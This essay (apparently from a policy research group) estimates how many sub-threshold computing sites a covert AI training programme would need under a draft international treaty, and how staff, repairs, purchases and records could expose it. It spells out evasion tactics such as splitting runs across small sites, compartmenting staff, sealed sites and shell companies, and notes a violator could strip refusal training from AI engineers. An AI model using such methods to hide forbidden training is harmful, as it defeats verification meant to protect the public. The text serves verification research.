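# How the number of secret computing sites affects the chance that a hidden AI programme is exposed

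## Why a hidden AI programme might use many small sites, and what would count as exposure

A hidden AI programme is an attempt by a state or company to train an AI model that an international agreement forbids, using computers it keeps secret. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted one in detail. Whether it could work depends on how likely a violator is to get caught, which depends heavily on how many sites the violator uses. A site is a separate place that holds some of the programme's AI chips. A covert network is all of a programme's sites, together with the people and suppliers that keep them running. The verifier is the state or international body that checks whether the parties comply with the agreement.

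### Why proposed agreements watch large clusters

Developers train an AI model by using chips to process an enormous amount of text and other data and adjust the model's internal values in small steps. The usual measure of this work is FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that training a leading model may occupy 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) equates to the consumption of roughly 80,000 households. A government can find a site that large from its grid connection or a satellite photograph. Finding every copy of a finished model is much harder, because a model is only a file. Most proposals therefore try to prevent dangerous training by monitoring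 large clusters of chips.

The strictest scheme of this sort is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. The ceiling is low by current standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation. To enforce the ceiling, the treaty would require owners of any cluster above a monitoring threshold of 16 H100-equivalents to register their chips and accept monitoring. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100, a common AI chip from the American company NVIDIA. (A later revision adds a limit on memory.) Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each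 state would have to bring every cluster above the threshold into a declared facility open to inspection.

The threshold of sixteen H100s is a compromise. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a single unregistered cluster could reach the banned level only very slowly. Few private individuals own that much hardware, so the threshold excludes hobbyists. A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce, because smaller clusters are harder to find. The drafters think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and they expect the search may become quite difficult for clusters of fewer than 100, which include those at their own threshold of sixteen.

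All this assumes, as Barnett spells out, that training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters. A programme that could spread a forbidden run over many clusters of sixteen chips or fewer would never own a single cluster big enough to register. On paper, the draft covers this case by counting chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, wherever they are, and by forbidding states from splitting up clusters to escape the rule. The covert network is therefore illegal as a whole, though each site, viewed alone, resembles lawful property.

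### How developers can split a training run

In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every small step, which requires the very fast cables inside a data centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for data to arrive.

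Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way round this in 2023 with DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then send one another a summary of how their copies have changed, average the changes, and start again from the result. In the original experiments, sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cut traffic by a factor of up to 500.

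The drawback is that the copies drift apart while they are out of contact, more so as their number grows. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing. Naively extending the trend to 10,000 copies implies that the same result would take six times the FLOP.

Companies have good reasons unrelated to evasion to improve these methods. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) recommends them for Europe, where no single location has enough power and the existing chips sit in clusters too small for frontier work. Google DeepMind has already trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed" training because one organisation coordinates all the locations, and they reserve "decentralised" for runs that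 pool the machines of many volunteers. A covert network would use distributed training.

Researchers disagree about how far this threatens an agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if the trend continues, frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz were less worried in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They argued that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, that each of the dispersed data centres would still be too big to hide, and that laying fibre-optic cable between them would require conspicuous construction work. Their argument is persuasive for a network of large data centres, but it has little bearing on a network of sixteen-chip sites on ordinary internet connections, which the article set aside as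 almost impossible at frontier scale.

### How many sites a forbidden run needs

That neglected case is the subject of Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. Rahman built a simulator that takes the losses measured in published experiments and estimates how large a network would have to be if no site exceeded 16 H100-equivalents and the run lasted no more than about two years. The results, with some well-known models for scale:

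| Size of training run | FLOP | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 |
| Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 10²⁵ | 34 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI; estimate) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 101 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI; estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2,880 |
| Threshold in California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 4,706 |

From the top row to the bottom, computing increases a hundredfold and the number of sites grows by a factor of more than two thousand, because each added copy of the model makes the whole network less efficient.

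The argument that big organisations leak barely applies to the violation in the top row. A programme that wants only to break the proposed ban needs two sites, and by the drafters' arithmetic one is nearly enough. Two rooms holding 32 chips in total do not require a large workforce or a conspicuous supply chain. The argument begins to apply somewhere between the 34 sites of a 10²⁵ run and the hundreds or thousands that the larger runs require.

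The number of sites needed for a given level of capability can also fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years, and the number of sites would fall from the table's 4,706 to 34. Rahman assumes that the yearly gain would fall to 50 per cent under an agreement restricting research, so the same reduction would take nearly six years. Any protection a verifier gets from the site count therefore depends on the research restrictions holding.

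Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the proposed ban's threshold, so the two-site estimate is close to what has already been done. The estimates in the bottom rows are much further from existing practice. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated them by as much as 250 times. Rahman thinks the extrapolations tend to understate what a violator could achieve, but also lists assumptions that favour the violator, including an unlimited supply of fresh training data. The site counts are also sensitive to internet connection speed, ranging from 16 to 3,082 for a 10²⁵ FLOP run. Finally, the simulator minimises the network's cost, so its results may not show the fewest sites possible.

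The table also measures the amount of computing, not the quality of the resulting model. A small site can hold only a small model, and past a certain point extra training improves a small model very little. Rahman estimates that the 4,706-site run would produce a model about as good as one trained in a single data centre on 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the run's nominal total.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, Rahman's own summary from April 2026, gives a much higher figure of "tens of thousands of nodes" (called sites here). It gives no run size for that figure, and the main table of the finished paper stops at 4,706. The lower figure is the better one to use because it comes with a run size and a method. Barnett, Rahman and the drafters of the treaty all work at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, so the case for the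 treaty and the estimates of how to evade it come from one group, which wants AI development halted.

### Four events that pass for discovery

People may call a secret programme exposed when somebody talks, when a verifier receives the report and believes it, when inspectors find a site, or when the verifier works out where all the sites are. These events need not happen in that order, and any of them can happen without the others.

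A leak happens when someone who knows about the programme tells an outsider, such as a cousin, a journalist or a foreign intelligence officer, even if the story goes no further. The leak rate measures only the chance that one informed person does this in a given year.

Exposure is the point at which a verifier has credible evidence that the covert network exists. An insider's report can provide that evidence, but only if it reaches the right people and they can tell it from the false reports they also receive, so treating every leak as an exposure overstates the danger to the programme. Purchase records or intercepted messages can also provide it without anyone talking, so a calculation based only on leaks misses some routes to exposure. Under the draft treaty, credible information also justifies a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected undeclared site.

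Finding a site does not by itself prove a violation. The treaty allows a site with sixteen chips, and MIRI concedes that the operator could simply deny doing anything prohibited. Rahman likewise warns that a regulator might be unable to show that the site belonged to a larger operation. To prove a violation, inspectors would also need traces of a forbidden run on the machines, or evidence that they were working with machines elsewhere. Since the draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, two full-sized sites engaged on the same run already exceed the threshold, and a verifier who can connect them has a case without knowing about the other 99 or 4,704. Rahman expects that inspecting even one site could turn up such evidence, which is plausible but untested.

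Knowing where all the sites are matters most for stopping the programme, as opposed to exposing it. Distributed training can continue after losing some of its chips. Douillard describes tests in which the team deliberately disabled whole groups of chips, and training carried on and took the groups back in when they returned. A verifier who shut 10 of 101 sites would leave about nine-tenths of the capacity running. Rahman therefore advises inspecting a suspected network all at once, not site by site. The draft treaty makes that hard because it allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless its governing council agrees to change the limit. At that rate, inspecting 101 sites would take about five years, and inspecting 4,706 would take more than two centuries. Having many sites gives a programme more ways to be noticed but also makes it slower to dismantle by inspection.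 A verifier could manage without locating every site if proof of the violation led to sanctions and the government responsible switched the machines off itself.

However many sites a programme uses, the verifier has limited time to expose it. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, other states may have no way to confirm that its owner has deleted every copy, so exposure after the run ends can lead to punishment but may not undo the violation. Rahman limits the length of a run because a very long one is overtaken by a later run that uses better chips, better software and more money. The longest sensible run, in years, is one divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates of these three factors. Rahman assumes slow growth under an agreement (6, 50 and 3 per cent a year, or about 0.49 in total as continuous rates), which gives 740 days. At present rates of progress, the limit would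 be about four and a half months. A programme could add sites to finish sooner, or use fewer and run for longer if it feared that a large network would be found. On Rahman's slow-growth assumptions, the verifier has at most about two years from the start of training in which exposure can still prevent the model from being made.

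## Counting the people a network of sites needs

The chance that someone exposes the programme within those two years depends partly on how many people it employs. Rahman expects a large network to need far more people than a single data centre, because somebody has to buy, install and maintain equipment at hundreds of locations. Rahman concludes that the network has "an attack surface proportional to its node count". If so, a network of 2,880 sites is about 28 times as vulnerable as one of 101.

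A network of secret computing sites needs two groups of people. The first is a core of leaders, researchers, engineers and security staff, whose size hardly depends on the number of sites. The second grows with every site and includes installers, repair technicians, guards and landlords. If the core has C people and each of S sites adds k more, the total is C + kS. This total is close to proportional to S only if kS is much larger than C.

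### The core

AI companies often list the people who worked on a model, which gives a rough size for the core team. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Counting only the main contributors lowers these figures to 85, 222 and 712.

The companies define a contributor differently, and the lists probably omit data-centre workers and suppliers' staff. GPT-4's list also leaves out Microsoft, which helped design and run the computers. But a secret programme that copied published methods and released nothing to the public could presumably manage with fewer people than these commercial products needed. GPT-4's 287 is a sensible starting value for C, and Gemini's 1,254 is a high one.

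Adding sites has little effect on these numbers. A training run split across sites needs some engineers who understand distributed training, but the same team can write the software for two sites or two thousand.

### What ordinary data centres suggest

Data centres employ few people once they are running. Lightcast's *Data Centers and the Local Workforce* puts permanent staff at 50 to 400 per data centre. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* reports that critics of the industry's job claims call data centres some of the least labour-intensive structures in the economy. According to Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job*, Google expects 200 permanent jobs at its 500-megawatt campus in Kansas City, or 0.4 per megawatt.

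Some estimates are higher because they count more kinds of worker. Classet's *How Many Jobs Does a Data Center Create*, a vendor's blog post, compares figures of about 50 and 157 jobs per data centre and explains that the larger includes outside suppliers, such as electricians on maintenance contracts. Pitcock (2026), in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, gives more than a thousand jobs per site, but Pitcock is an Oracle executive arguing for Oracle's own projects.

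These ratios transfer badly to a covert network. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a 16-chip site draws about 26 kilowatts, including cooling. All 2,880 sites together would draw about 75 megawatts, and at Google's ratio they would need a permanent staff of 30, or one person for every 96 sites. But a covert network's technicians would have to travel between sites, while Google's can walk from one machine to the next. Staffing ratios also depend on the type of business. Revelio Labs' *Not All Data Centers Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that companies renting out data-centre space employ more than ten times as many people per square foot as companies running their own, partly because they need sales and customer-support staff. A covert network has no customers and would not need those staff. A better estimate starts from the work that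 each site requires.

Two servers in a locked room do not obviously need a guard, and a programme is more likely to post none. If it did post guards, they could outnumber all other staff. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes about five people, so guarding 101 sites would take roughly 500 people and guarding 2,880 would take more than 14,000. An analyst who learned that a programme posted guards should therefore raise the headcount estimate sharply.

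### The repair load

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained those models, records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100 chips, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a 16-chip site running about 140,000 chip-hours a year would have about 2.8 failures a year. A network of 101 sites would have about 280, and one of 2,880 sites would have about 8,100. A technician who made two visits every working day would make about 500 a year, so about 16 technicians could attend to every failure at 2,880 sites.

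Not every failure requires a technician to visit the site. Rahman calls all 419 events hardware failures, but Meta attributed only about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Restarting the job clears some of those too. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovery from such failures, cites figures showing that restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7 per cent of failures at ByteDance and 73 per cent in a study of 256 chips. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, but that is how often the run needed help to keep going, not how often a machine needed repair. A big cluster can carry on with spare machines while a broken one waits for a technician, whereas a site with two servers has no spare.

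More recent measurements suggest somewhat lower failure rates. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 chips, or about 1.7 a year for a two-server site. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers with NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, or 1.8 per server per year. By Parshall's figures, one such server exceeds the computing limit for a whole site. Parshall allows for roughly one hands-on repair per 16-chip site per year.

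Travel time matters as much as the failure rate. Parshall assigns one or two full-time technicians to 130 sites, which implies that each technician makes at most 130 visits a year, far below 500. In the table below, the low end of each range assumes that restarting clears 73 per cent of failures, and the high end that every failure needs a visit.

| Sites | Failures a year | Visits a year | Technicians at 500 visits each | Technicians at 125 visits each |
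|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 95 | 26–95 | under 1 | under 1 |
| 101 | 280 | 76–280 | under 1 | 1–3 |
| 2,880 | 8,100 | 2,200–8,100 | 4–16 | 17–65 |
| 4,706 | 13,200 | 3,600–13,200 | 7–26 | 28–106 |

Failures depend on the number of chips, so a single data centre with the same chips would have about as many. Dispersal increases the repair load mainly by wasting computing. In Rahman's 101-site run, only about a quarter of the computing is effective, so one large cluster could do the same work with about a quarter of the chips and a quarter of the repairs. The number of chips per site also varies. Rahman's 625-site network uses fifty older A100 chips at each site. At the same failure rate per chip, it would have about 5,500 failures a year, two-thirds as many as the 2,880-site network.

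A programme might also do without repairs. Microsoft did this with Project Natick, a sealed module of 864 servers that spent two years on the seabed off Orkney. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reports that under 1 per cent of the servers failed and that the failed ones stayed offline until Microsoft raised the module. Natick held no AI chips, however, and the same paper treats hands-on maintenance as the binding constraint on large training runs in sealed sites. If each site needed one repair a year, as Parshall assumes, and a single fault stopped a site for good, about 14 per cent of sites would still be running after two years, and the network would have delivered about 43 per cent of its intended computing. Making up the loss would take more than twice as many sites, and more people to equip them.

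### Installation

Setting up a site takes more labour than maintaining it, but over a shorter period. This is also true of ordinary data centres, for which Lightcast puts the construction workforce at 1,000 to 10,000. According to Built In, the first Stargate data centre, in Abilene, Texas, took 6,400 workers to build one gigawatt, or 6.4 per megawatt. Chmura, an economics consultancy, cites a peak workforce of only 0.7 to 2.0 per megawatt. The gap may be partly because a peak figure includes only the people present at one time. A count of everyone who worked on a site is more useful for estimating exposure, because a builder who leaves after a month still knows what was built.

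A network in existing buildings avoids most of this construction. That weakens Rahman's contrast between a distributed operation and a small team inside one secure facility, because somebody has to build that facility. Each small site still needs people to deliver, mount, wire and connect two servers. Parshall points out that electricians, internet providers and facilities workers might notice something unusual about a room that uses as much electricity as about twenty American households.

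If each site took ten person-days to equip, eight people could equip 101 sites in six months, while 2,880 sites would need about 230 people. The ten-day figure is a guess, but if it is right, the 230 installers would outnumber the 16 repair technicians by about 14 to 1. Equipping the sites more slowly would require fewer installers at once, but it would leave chips idle during the two years or so in which the run has to finish.

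### Travelling crews and local crews

The damage one technician could do depends on how the programme divides the work. If 16 travelling technicians served 2,880 sites, each would look after 180. A verifier who recruited one of them would learn 180 addresses and might be able to show that the sites were working together, which is needed to prove a violation.

Local workers would know one address each, but the programme would need at least 2,880 of them. With one coordinator for every fifty workers, it would need another 58 people to hire, pay and instruct them, each of whom would know roughly fifty addresses. Using local crews would therefore reduce how much any one person could reveal, but some staff would still know many sites.

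Parshall thinks a single technician might be able to cover 130 sites if they were close together, but the sites would then draw as much power from one part of the electricity grid as thousands of households. Spreading them out makes the demand less conspicuous but requires more people.

### Who knows what the machines are for

Headcount overstates the risk of exposure because many of these people would not be aware staff, meaning people who know enough to reveal that the programme breaks the rules. The draft treaty allows anyone to own sixteen unregistered H100s, so a single site would look legal to an electrician or landlord. A technician who services dozens of nearly identical rooms for the same employer has much more reason to suspect that they are connected.

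Baker and colleagues list the employees who would have information about an undeclared computing operation with thousands of chips. The list includes researchers, the officials in charge, construction, maintenance and security workers, suppliers, and finance, procurement and legal staff. It fits a hidden data centre better than a single room with two servers, where a maintenance worker could easily mistake the job for ordinary business.

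The next table assumes a core of 287 people, all of them aware. It counts travelling technicians and local coordinators as aware, and landlords and local technicians as unaware. Each site has one landlord, and under the local arrangement it also has one technician. Travelling technicians make 500 visits a year and attend to every failure. The table excludes installers and guards.

| Sites | Travelling crew: aware | Travelling crew: unaware | Local crews: aware | Local crews: unaware |
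|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 288 | 34 | 288 | 68 |
| 101 | 288 | 101 | 289 | 202 |
| 2,880 | 303 | 2,880 | 345 | 5,760 |
| 4,706 | 313 | 4,706 | 381 | 9,412 |

On these assumptions, Rahman's claim of proportionality holds for unaware staff but not for aware staff. Going from 34 sites to 4,706, a 138-fold increase, raises the number of aware staff by less than a third. That rise would be even smaller with a core as large as Gemini's.

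The result depends on how well the programme can limit what each person knows to what the job requires, which is called compartmentation. If one in ten of the landlords and local technicians worked out what the machines were for, a 101-site network with local crews would have about 310 aware people and a 2,880-site network about 920. The number of aware people would then triple while the number of sites grew 28-fold. Installers could add to this increase, especially any who worked at many sites.

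People who don't know about a secret programme can still help a verifier expose it. Baker and colleagues note that unsuspecting employees may know facts that contradict their employer's declarations, and propose that inspectors let employees check the relevant declarations in private. For example, an electrician might remember wiring a server room at an address where the company has declared no computers. Someone who doesn't realise they have useful evidence is unlikely to come forward, so the verifier has to find them and ask the right question.

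All of these networks are much smaller than the Manhattan Project, which employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, including construction workers, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. The largest total in the table is below 10,000 people, of whom fewer than 400 are aware.

The true number of people could be much smaller, because the site counts are so uncertain. Parshall used a modified version of Rahman's simulator and assumed internet connections ten times as fast. Parshall's estimate for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is between 131 and 298 sites, depending on each site's memory, compared with 4,706 in Rahman's table. With 298 sites, even local crews would involve only about 600 landlords and technicians.

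### What automation changes

AI is likely to shrink the core staff first. Baker and colleagues expect that developing models will take fewer people, although leaders and the staff who build and maintain data centres may still be needed. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Scher adds that these systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A violator could remove that training, but the people who removed it could become whistleblowers.

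Physical work is harder to automate. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training system in which software handles most failures with little help from staff, but how soon a broken machine returns to service depends mainly on when an outside company can work on its AI chips. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that the vendor has to repair many hardware failures. Outside repairs bring in more people, and any replacement parts leave purchase records.

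*HardwareDx* (2026) shows that software can now diagnose faults in machines with more than 100 replaceable parts and prescribe a repair, but a technician still has to go to the machine to carry it out. Such a tool may reduce the expertise a repair requires, which could make it more practical to use local workers with little training instead of travelling specialists.

The number of sites affects the number of aware staff more as the core shrinks. If automation cut the core from 287 people to 30, a 34-site network with local crews would have 31 aware people and a 4,706-site network would have 124. That is four times as many, compared with about 1.3 times before automation. About three-quarters of the larger network's aware staff would be coordinators who manage sites, so a verifier who watched only known AI researchers would miss most of the people able to expose it.

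## Following purchases, contracts and deliveries

A covert network also leaves records with suppliers that know nothing about it, because every site needs chips, a room, electricity and an internet line. A verifier can use those records even if all the staff who know about the programme keep it secret.

### What each site has to obtain

| Item | Outsiders who see the transaction | What makes the number of records grow |
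|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | Manufacturer, reseller, bank, customs if imported | Chips, if bought in many orders; nothing, if bought in bulk |
| Delivery to the site | Freight company, driver | Sites |
| Lease | Landlord, letting agent | Sites |
| Power connection | Electricity company, electrician | Sites |
| Cooling | Equipment supplier, installer | Sites |
| Internet line | Internet provider | Sites |
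| Insurance | Insurer, broker | Sites, if each has its own policy; nothing, if one policy covers all or the programme goes without |
| Spare parts | Manufacturer or repair company, courier | Chips |

A programme that bought all its chips in one order would leave no more purchase records for 2,880 sites than for one data centre. It could rent 2,880 rooms in one contract only if a single landlord owned them all. If the programme paid separately each month for rent, electricity and internet, it would make 72 payments per site over a two-year run, or about 7,300 for a network of 101 sites and about 207,000 for one of 2,880. If landlords included electricity and internet in the rent, those totals would fall by two-thirds, but the landlords would then see how much power the rooms used.

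Hardly any of these payments would look unusual. A power company has thousands of customers that use as much electricity as a 16-chip site. An order for AI chips is far more distinctive, because few businesses buy them in quantity. The records that increase with the number of sites are therefore the least informative, at least when an analyst looks at them one at a time.

### What the chips cost

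Rahman estimates the hardware bill for each size of network. The figures cover chips, servers and networking equipment but not rent, power or wages. (The GH200 is an NVIDIA chip with more memory than the H100.)

| Size of training run | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 32 H100 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 544 GH200 | $31 million |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 1,616 GH200 | $91 million |
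| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 31,250 A100 | $441 million |
| GPT-5 | 2,880 | 46,080 H100 | $2.3 billion |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 75,296 H100 | $3.8 billion |

The cost per site stays between $0.7 million and $0.9 million, so total spending rises almost in proportion to the number of sites. A university department might make the purchase in the top row of the table, but the one in the bottom row would be a major order for any chip seller.

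A change in the rules could increase the number of sites much more than it increases spending. Rahman wants the monitoring threshold to limit a cluster's memory as well as its computing capacity, which would rule out sites with fifty A100s. Rahman estimates that a violator would then need about five times as many sites to produce a model of the same quality, while the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run would rise by only about half. The number of leases and electricity accounts would therefore grow much more than spending on chips.

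### Private buyers and states

Rahman judges that purchases of this size are easy to detect when a private organisation makes them in a market economy. A private buyer depends on banks, landlords and power companies that it does not control, and a court can order any of them to hand over their files. A government runs the customs service and may also own the power company, the telephone network and the buildings. A lease is then an arrangement between two government departments, and the violator itself holds any records. Rahman rates a chip registry as highly effective against private violators but only moderately effective against states.

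Chips are the hardest item for a state to supply to itself. Few countries can make advanced ones, and the rest have to buy from foreign sellers whose files another government can inspect, much as Iraq had to buy equipment abroad for its nuclear programme. By contrast, the records that grow with the number of sites are the ones a state can most easily control. When a state runs the programme, using many sites may therefore add very little to the records outsiders can see.

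### How chip smugglers came to light

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Prosecutions for breaking that rule are the closest thing to direct evidence of how large hidden purchases are discovered. Many of the details below are allegations that no court has yet tested.

The best-documented case is Operation Gatekeeper. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million of the funding came by wire transfer from China. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty. Two other men charged in the case have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. It puts the number of chips at around 7,000, enough to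 equip Rahman's 101-site network four times.

The first shipment reached Hong Kong without trouble. Export-control agents stopped a later one in Atlanta in February 2025, and Hsu switched to warehouses near New York. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against one of the two men, Fanyue Gong, agents interviewed a representative of the company that ran the warehouses on 10 May and learned that 14 pallets were waiting in New Jersey, with 26 more on the way. Two days later, an undercover agent watched workers cover NVIDIA's labels with those of a company that apparently did not exist. Agents then removed more than $30 million of equipment. How they found the warehouse company is not public, but Erich Grunewald, who researches chip smuggling, told The Wire China that somebody had reported the scheme with no prospect of a reward.

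The complaint also suggests that workers may become suspicious even if nobody tells them what their work is for. Gong allegedly organised the labelling through a group chat of 20 to 30 people. One worker told agents that Gong had never explained the purpose of the job. But the worker had seen videos about the export ban, recognised the products and suspected that "it was not a good thing". A covert network's installers could become suspicious in the same way, particularly if an AI agreement were in the news.

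In another case, the suppliers stopped the sale. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle* describes how three men allegedly began planning in May 2023 and ordered 750 servers for about $170 million that October, using a Thai company's name. During a compliance review, the seller noticed that someone copied into an email had a company in China, and that nobody from the Thai company was included. The chip manufacturer then tried to confirm who would use the machines and failed. The sale did not go through, nor did an attempt to buy 500 more servers in the name of a second Thai company. The Daily Signal reports that NVIDIA and the server maker Supermicro alerted the authorities.

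The largest case shows that buying in large volumes gives little protection against exposure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises an indictment alleging that one company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as a front for Chinese customers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Super Micro, whose co-founder is among the three people charged. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty and that a broker pleaded guilty in November 2026.

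At Rahman's prices, $2.5 billion would pay for the whole 2,880-site network, and the value of the few weeks of shipments would cover the 625-site one. One buyer placed the orders. The defendants also allegedly deceived the manufacturer's auditors and tried to deceive government inspectors. Prosecutors have not said what exposed the scheme.

### What the prosecutions cannot show

None of this gives a detection rate, because undetected smuggling produces no cases. A year without prosecutions could mean that nobody was smuggling or that no smuggler was caught. Lennart Heim, who doubted that anyone could hide a network of large data centres, asked how many more schemes there were like the one in Houston.

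The cases are also a poor guide to which kind of evidence works best. Investigators have reason to protect their sources, so a case that appears to rest on documents may have begun with an informant. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2025) was unusually open in saying that an anonymous tip-off led to its 2025 investigation into server fraud. Three men face charges over transactions worth $390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025).

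Some schemes lasted longer than the two years a forbidden training run would take. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a four-person Florida conspiracy that ran for 26 months and got 400 A100s to China before law enforcement stopped two further shipments. Those chips would be enough for eight of Rahman's fifty-chip sites. Tom's Hardware reports that a Californian company allegedly made more than 20 shipments over 33 months. These periods overstate the time to exposure if investigators watched for months before making arrests. Even so, they make it unsafe to assume that a suspicious purchase will be discovered before the model is finished.

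A covert network would be harder to trace than these smuggling schemes in some ways and easier in others. If it used domestic chips, it would avoid the customs filings created when smugglers move goods across a border. But it would have to house, power and repair its machines until the run ends, whereas a smuggler can sell them and move on.

### Joining separate records

Each purchase or lease may look innocent, so the verifier has to find the ones that belong together. Banks and financial investigators face the same problem. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some criminals split large sums into smaller deposits. This practice, known as structuring, is itself a crime. Banks must also add together cash deposits that they know were made for the same person on the same day. Rahman proposes applying the same principle to audits of organisations suspected of hiding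 purchases of computing equipment. The draft treaty's rule on linked chips works in the same way.

An analyst would first standardise names and addresses, so that two spellings of a company's name are not counted as two companies. The analyst would then look for details that separate records share, such as a payer, an address, a freight agent or a part's serial number. The total chips and electricity use of each linked group can then be compared with the monitoring threshold. Three 16-chip rooms with the same payer might form a 48-chip cluster, which is worth a closer look even though each room is lawful on its own.

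The Houston investigation worked in much this way once agents had a starting point. The warehouse company's delivery orders carried shipping codes in the same format as those in the workers' group chat. Export filings described goods as "adapters", matching the false labels agents had seen on the chips. The filings listed a Colorado company as the exporter, but its address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it, and agents found no valid bank account. The contact person on its paperwork worked for a technology company in Shenzhen. A freight document listed a Hong Kong logistics company as the recipient of one shipment, and that company had sent at least $1.5 million to Hsu's business in Houston. No single document proved much, but the repeated names connected a buyer in Texas to a warehouse in New Jersey and a customer in China.

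Mismatched records can also arouse suspicion. In the Californian case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that companies in Hong Kong and China paid for the goods, rather than the companies named as recipients. The Florida group bought its chips through Janford Realtor, a firm that had never taken part in a property transaction. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes a computer dealer who allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies, although shipping companies would not normally pay for AI servers. A bank or seller could notice any of these mismatches without knowing anything about AI.

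The number of sites begins to matter when a verifier combines records. If one company paid the rent on fifty sites, a verifier who questioned one landlord could identify the company and then find the other 49 addresses. Using a different company for each site would break that link, but somebody would have to register, fund and manage all those companies, and each would leave its own records. Repairs also create links, because a request for a replacement part can tie a chip's serial number to an address.

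### False alarms from ordinary server rooms

Many lawful businesses rent a small room, fill it with servers and pay for extra electricity and a fast internet line. Nobody has measured how often a search for covert sites would flag these businesses by mistake. As an invented example, suppose a country has 100,000 ordinary server rooms. A screening method that flags 90 per cent of covert sites and 1 per cent of ordinary rooms would produce 1,000 false alarms.

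| Covert sites | Covert sites flagged | Ordinary rooms flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 101 | 91 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 2,880 | 2,592 | 1,000 | 72% |

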